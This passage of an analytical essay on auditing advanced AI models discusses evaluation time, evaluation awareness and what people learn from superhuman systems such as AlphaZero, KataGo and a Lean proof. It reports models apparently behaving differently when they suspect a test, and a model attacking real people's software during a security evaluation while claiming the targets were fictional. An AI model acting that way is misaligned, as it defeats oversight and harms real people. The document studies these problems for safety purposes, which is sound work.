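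Outside evaluators have had more time but less access. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had ten business days to give Claude Mythos 5.1 tasks and read its written reasoning. It wanted to know how good the model was at AI research, and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee (METR, 2026). Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

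METR's observations of the next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, date from 23 September 2026. METR (2026) published them 47 days later, on 9 November, when they were already out of date. It referred readers to its newer assessment, which was based on much more internal information.

### Models that suspect a test

With all these methods, auditors want to know how a model behaves in ordinary use but can usually observe it only in a test. A model can behave differently in a test if it recognizes that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. This is the most serious threat to the results in this section, and it is growing.

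Anthropic's researchers found internal signs that Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested in about 29 per cent of conversations, often when it had not written this. For Mythos 5.2, they counted only cases where the suspicion was linked to a choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that they found this in 43 per cent of audit conversations, compared with between 32 and 36 per cent for three earlier models. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in a British government test, an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. The institute also finds that models' written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide to what they are doing.

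These percentages measure different things, and a model that suspects a test may still behave as it normally would. But if it behaves better, the audit is much weaker evidence. An auditor who sees no misconduct in n independent trials can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 3/n, which is 0.14 per cent for 2,100 conversations. If the model suspects a test in 96 per cent of those conversations and always behaves well when it does, only 84 conversations are evidence about ordinary use. The limit then rises to 3.6 per cent, so a model that did serious harm in one task out of thirty could pass the audit.

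Auditors have to measure how much the suspicion changes a model's behaviour to know where the truth lies between those two limits. Anthropic had done this for Sonnet 4.5 by subtracting the internal pattern for recognising a test. cheema complains that the Mythos 5.2 card contains little or no such estimate, so readers can't tell how far to discount its results. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

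A model can also make the opposite error and mistake the real world for a test. In July 2026 Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software of real people during a British security evaluation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model frequently argued, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The investigators found similar results in other companies' models. They advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it thinks nothing is real.

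Anthropic and the British institute agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether newer models did better because training had improved them or because they had become better at noticing when they were being evaluated. Both organisations had good access to the models but could not settle this from the results. A company deciding whether to release a model would need to know which explanation was correct.

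### How much time is on offer

Governments and companies have begun to set periods in which people could examine a new model before it is released or used to help build the next one. A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary arrangement under which the government would see the most advanced models up to 30 days before release (Lawfare, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*). In November, Amodei proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor.

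| Period | Length |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's alignment testing of Mythos Preview before internal use as an agent | 24 hours |
| METR's access to Mythos 5.1 | 10 business days |
| Anthropic's own wait before a new model helps to improve later ones | 14 days |
| US government access before release | Up to 30 days |
| Amodei's proposed wait | 60 to 90 days |

In the historical cases, 30 days would have been enough for four of the seven descriptions and one of the five predictions. Ninety days would also have been enough for the typewriter bug and the Zero, but not for Tunny, Sturgeon or PURPLE. The analysts in these cases had much worse access than a developer has to its own model, so the comparison may be too pessimistic. But their targets were far smaller, and none changed its behavior because it had detected the analysts.

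The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a delay of only 14 days for itself. Amodei said that the company might lengthen this, and that even a short delay stops a new model from immediately working on the next. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer hopelessly inadequate against the danger of AI that improves itself. The delay is also short for examining a model, with time for several audits like Bowman's but hardly for a thorough study of why a model behaves as it does. Anthropic's promise covers only how it will use the model in those two weeks, not who will study it. The company has separately postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, partly to work on safeguards.

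Working quickly can mean missing things even in a simple search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 test records in July 2026 for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. Anthropic wanted to publish quickly, so it relied on an AI agent to find the relevant records, and the agent overlooked a set of them. The company noticed this in August, while gathering records for METR, and found a fourth incident to add to the three it had announced. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. Both searches covered written records of past actions, which are much easier to check than a model's intentions.

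AI is also shortening the time between models. METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If auditing does not speed up as much, auditors will fall further behind with each model, however long each review lasts.

Evaluators can learn more in a short period if they don't have to start from nothing. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access like that of its own staff (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The company cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, the firm that made the sparse autoencoders used in AuditBench. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential material and ask for a delay in publication. *We Must Pace the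 Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law with five elements: embedded evaluators, risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. An embedded evaluator can follow a model through training and ask to see its data, which all but the losing team had in the first auditing game.

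## What people have learned from AI systems better than themselves

Samuel Bowman could recognise sabotage when he read about it in a model's conversations. Examiners can't count on recognising a problem when the system is better than they are at the task. If a superhuman chess program makes a strange move, they may not be able to tell whether it is a blunder or the best move. AI systems now outperform people at chess, Go, and parts of physics and mathematics, and these cases give some evidence of what people can still find out about such systems.

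### Chess concepts inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then explores possible continuations. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked in the network's activations for ideas that human players lack and tried to teach them to grandmasters, as described in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

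They represented a concept as a list of numbers, v, as long as the list of activations, z, in one layer. To score a position for a concept, one multiplies each activation by the matching number in v and adds the results, which gives v · z. The researchers took a position and recorded the line of play that AlphaZero preferred and another that its search had rated lower. They then looked for a v that satisfied

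v · z(preferred) ≥ v · z(rejected)

at every step of the two lines. Many lists would do, so they chose one that used as few of the activations as possible.

Suppose a layer has only three activations. In the preferred line they are (2, 1, 5) after one move and (3, 1, 4) after two, while in the rejected line they are (1, 3, 5) and (1, 2, 4). The list (1, 0, 0) scores the preferred line 2 and 3 and the rejected line 1 and 1, so it passes. The list (1, −1, 0) also passes, but the method favors the simpler list. The real layer had 16,384 activations, and the researchers compared each preferred line with several rejected ones to reduce accidental matches.

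They searched the layers where they most expected to find something new. In one late layer, the activations from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for games between grandmasters. The positions were no more varied, so the network apparently made distinctions in its own games that it didn't make in human ones. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in another chess network. Detectors for human concepts such as control of the centre were up to 85 per cent accurate in its early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent accurate in its deeper ones. The deeper layers may hold unfamiliar ideas, or familiar ones in a form the detectors missed.

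Most of the candidate concepts from AlphaZero were useless or already known. To focus on advanced ideas, the researchers used positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. They then tested whether each concept could be taught to another network. For each concept, they looked for an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished one in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating it. They trained this student on some of those positions and tested it on others. These students improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The teaching test eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

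To test for novelty, the researchers rebuilt each remaining concept from the directions found in human games, and then from those found in AlphaZero's. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions always gave the closer match, which eliminated another 27.1 per cent. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would have survived both filters.

### Four grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the human test. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, usually four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

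| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further, attacking Black's position to provoke a pawn move, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This took an extra move, but the pawn move left Black's king exposed. White could later give up the queen, the most valuable piece, for a bishop and a knight and still stand better. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would have lost. The grandmaster solved none of four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four after it.

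The improvement is probably not just luck. The players did better on eight of the thirteen concepts, the same on three and worse on two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give this average a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small, because the spread of gains and losses across the concepts implies at least 0.3. The average gain is still more than twice this larger standard error.

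It is much less clear what the grandmasters learned. The study had no human control group, such as players who saw AlphaZero's lines for randomly chosen positions, though the researchers made that comparison for the student networks. The grandmasters may simply have realised that these puzzles had surprising answers and started looking for surprising moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players of this standard look for such moves anyway. They call the study a proof of concept and say a larger one is needed.

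A control group would also have shown how much the researchers gained by looking inside the network. They used its activations to choose the lessons, but the grandmasters saw only positions and moves, which anyone can get by running the program. Go players apparently improved without lessons chosen this way after AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues, they improved by abandoning traditional strategies.

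On the four levels of result, the grandmasters became better at predicting AlphaZero, but nobody could describe the concepts well. The researchers admit that their verbal explanations may miss much of what the examples have in common, and a new idea may not have a word yet. People can evidently pick up part of a stronger system's knowledge from well-chosen examples. But these four grandmasters, who were among the best players in the world, still missed more than half of the final puzzles.

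### Beating a Go program without explaining it

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory, and capture a group of the opponent's stones by filling all the empty points next to it. KataGo, the strongest program that anyone can download, plays far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97 per cent of games when KataGo was running at superhuman settings.

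The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. KataGo had learned by playing against itself, whereas the attacker learned only from games against a fixed copy of KataGo, so it could specialise in that copy's mistakes. Training the attacker took less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The attacker first won on what was almost a technicality. It tricked the Go program KataGo into passing its turn too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this trick and trained a new attacker, which built a group of stones, let KataGo surround it with a ring, and then surrounded the ring. KataGo failed to defend the ring until it was too late. It still lost 72 per cent of games when it considered ten million positions before each move.

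The attacking programs were bad at Go and lost even to amateurs. But people could see from the recorded games how the ring attack worked, and human experts learned to use it to beat KataGo consistently. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that it also works against other leading programs, including Leela Zero and FineArt. The experts could beat a much stronger system without having to explain how it chose its moves. American pilots had a similarly partial understanding of the SA-2 missile when they dodged it.

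The weakness was much harder to fix than to find, even though people can easily teach a novice to avoid the trap. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2025) tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developer had already adopted in December 2022, was to start a small share of the training games from positions taken from the attack. This stopped the original attacker completely, so the researchers trained new attackers. For the second defence, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds.

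| Defended program | Positions considered per move | Games won by a new attacker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |

The 27 per cent figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research. The December 2023 version plays better than any person even when it considers only 64 positions per move, so all these attackers were beating superhuman opponents.

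The third defence replaced the type of network that all the vulnerable programs shared. The researchers trained a new program to professional strength, but the ring attack worked on it too. They now suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never learn to judge situations that neither side would create.

The defences had some effect. The attacker that won 81 per cent of its games against the nine-round version won only 4 per cent when KataGo considered 4,096 positions. People also found the hardened program more difficult to beat. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers, beat the December 2023 version by hand in March 2024, but only when it was hardly searching, and *Adversarial policies in Go* notes that the attack requires more precision as the search increases. The latest KataGo version tested was from May 2024, so current versions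 may be stronger.

Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring, which people found easy to recognise. KataGo had learned to resist the examples in its training without learning the general rule. The same could happen to a language model retrained after each audit, and it would be harder to notice because many kinds of misconduct are less obvious than a lost game of Go.

### Models of genomes and proteins

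Scientific models may have learned facts about nature that no scientist knows. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, was trained on DNA sequences much as a language model is trained on text. Working with the institute, Goodfire applied sparse autoencoders to one of the model's layers and found many features that corresponded to known biological concepts. In August 2025, MIT News reported similar work on protein language models, in which researchers identified the features these models use to make predictions. The researchers hope this will help scientists choose the right model when looking for drugs or vaccine targets.

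Goodfire measured how well each feature matched an established concept. This is a sensible way to check that a feature means something, but it can't distinguish a discovery from a mistake. Suppose a feature is active at 100 places in a genome, and biologists have already labelled 80 of them as sites of a certain kind. The other 20 may be the model's mistakes or real sites that nobody has found, but a score based on existing labels counts them all as mistakes.

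An unfamiliar feature is only a promising hypothesis until someone tests it experimentally. A laboratory could test this one by altering the DNA at those 20 places and observing what happens in a cell. Suppressing the feature inside the model would show only whether the model uses it, and a model can make good predictions from a pattern that merely accompanies the real cause.

### When the examiners' answers are wrong

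Examiners with an answer key can still misgrade a system that is better than they are. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished problems collected from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The specialists also supplied the answers, usually as numbers that nobody could guess.

The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 49 of the 50 at an average cost of under three dollars each. The researchers had initially marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions. In each case, the corrected solution agreed with Astra's.

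The paper does not give the number of cases, but if there were five, Astra would have disagreed with the original key six times and been right five times. The weakest agent, which solved 21 problems, would have disagreed with it about 31 times and been right only about twice. As a system improves, errors in the answer key account for a growing share of its apparent mistakes.

The specialists could correct their errors because they could redo the calculations. If a problem had been too hard for them, a right answer marked wrong would probably have stayed marked wrong. Such errors matter even more in training than in testing, because developers who reward a model for matching a faulty answer key teach it to reproduce the key's errors.

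The test is a limited measure of Astra's ability. Each agent attempted the full set once under each set of conditions, and the researchers marked only the final answers, so an agent could have reached the right number by poor reasoning. Astra was also sometimes wrong when it disagreed with people, so the examiners couldn't have always deferred to it. Without web access, it wrongly dismissed two of the problems as impossible to solve.

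### A proof that nobody has read

Mathematicians have a more reliable way to check a superior system's work. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs so precisely that a computer can check that every step follows from the ones before it. Nobody has to understand why the theorem is true to run the check. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) describes downloading all the Lean proofs that OpenAI released in October 2026, part of a collection of hundreds of AI-generated results. He confirmed that they were consistent, though he says he didn't understand any of them.

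On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. The zeta function encodes the prime numbers, and Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the hypothesis gives the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

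Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note, but no paper explaining the argument. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day using several checking programs. People still had to check that the final statement was the Riemann hypothesis, but that takes far less reading than the proof.

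Understanding it will take much longer. McBurnett reports that no human had read it through by 30 November. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician and a leading advocate of Lean, said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a version in ordinary mathematical prose would run to 60,000 pages, according to Alpöge, who admitted that his earlier figure of more than 250,000 was a joke. Reading 60,000 pages at 20 a day would take more than eight years. Alpöge suspects that most of the proof is unnecessary, so it may contain a much shorter one.

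De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that an argument nobody can follow does not deserve to be called a proof. They think a proof has to be something people can share, understand and gain insight from. They concede that mathematicians' proofs often have gaps and small mistakes, which readers fill in or correct from their own knowledge. Their definition describes well what mathematicians want from a proof, but it doesn't make the theorem any less certain. Mathematicians have long published results that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and they can now rely on those results without reading Alpöge's code.

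The disagreement is therefore mostly about what mathematicians should do next. In a lecture that summer, the mathematician Terence Tao argued that they should place less value on being first to prove something and more on "proof digestion", which includes explaining a result and finding the right proof to replace the first one. *AI is turning math into a science* (Cutts, 2026) compares mathematicians to astronomers who used to be their own telescopes. Mathematicians now have to study results that came from elsewhere, as other scientists do.

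Even if they fully understood the proof, they would not know how Claude had found it. A finished proof shows why a theorem follows from what mathematicians already accept, but it leaves out the failed attempts and whatever led Claude to the ones that worked. To learn that, researchers would have to examine the model's records and activations, as Schut and colleagues did with AlphaZero's.

People can trust the theorem without that knowledge, because a checking program applies the same test to each step whether an honest or a deceptive system wrote it. This makes formal proof one of the few ways people can safely use work they cannot judge for themselves. But it works only for claims that someone can state exactly, and nobody knows how to write "this model will not sabotage our research" as a theorem in Lean.
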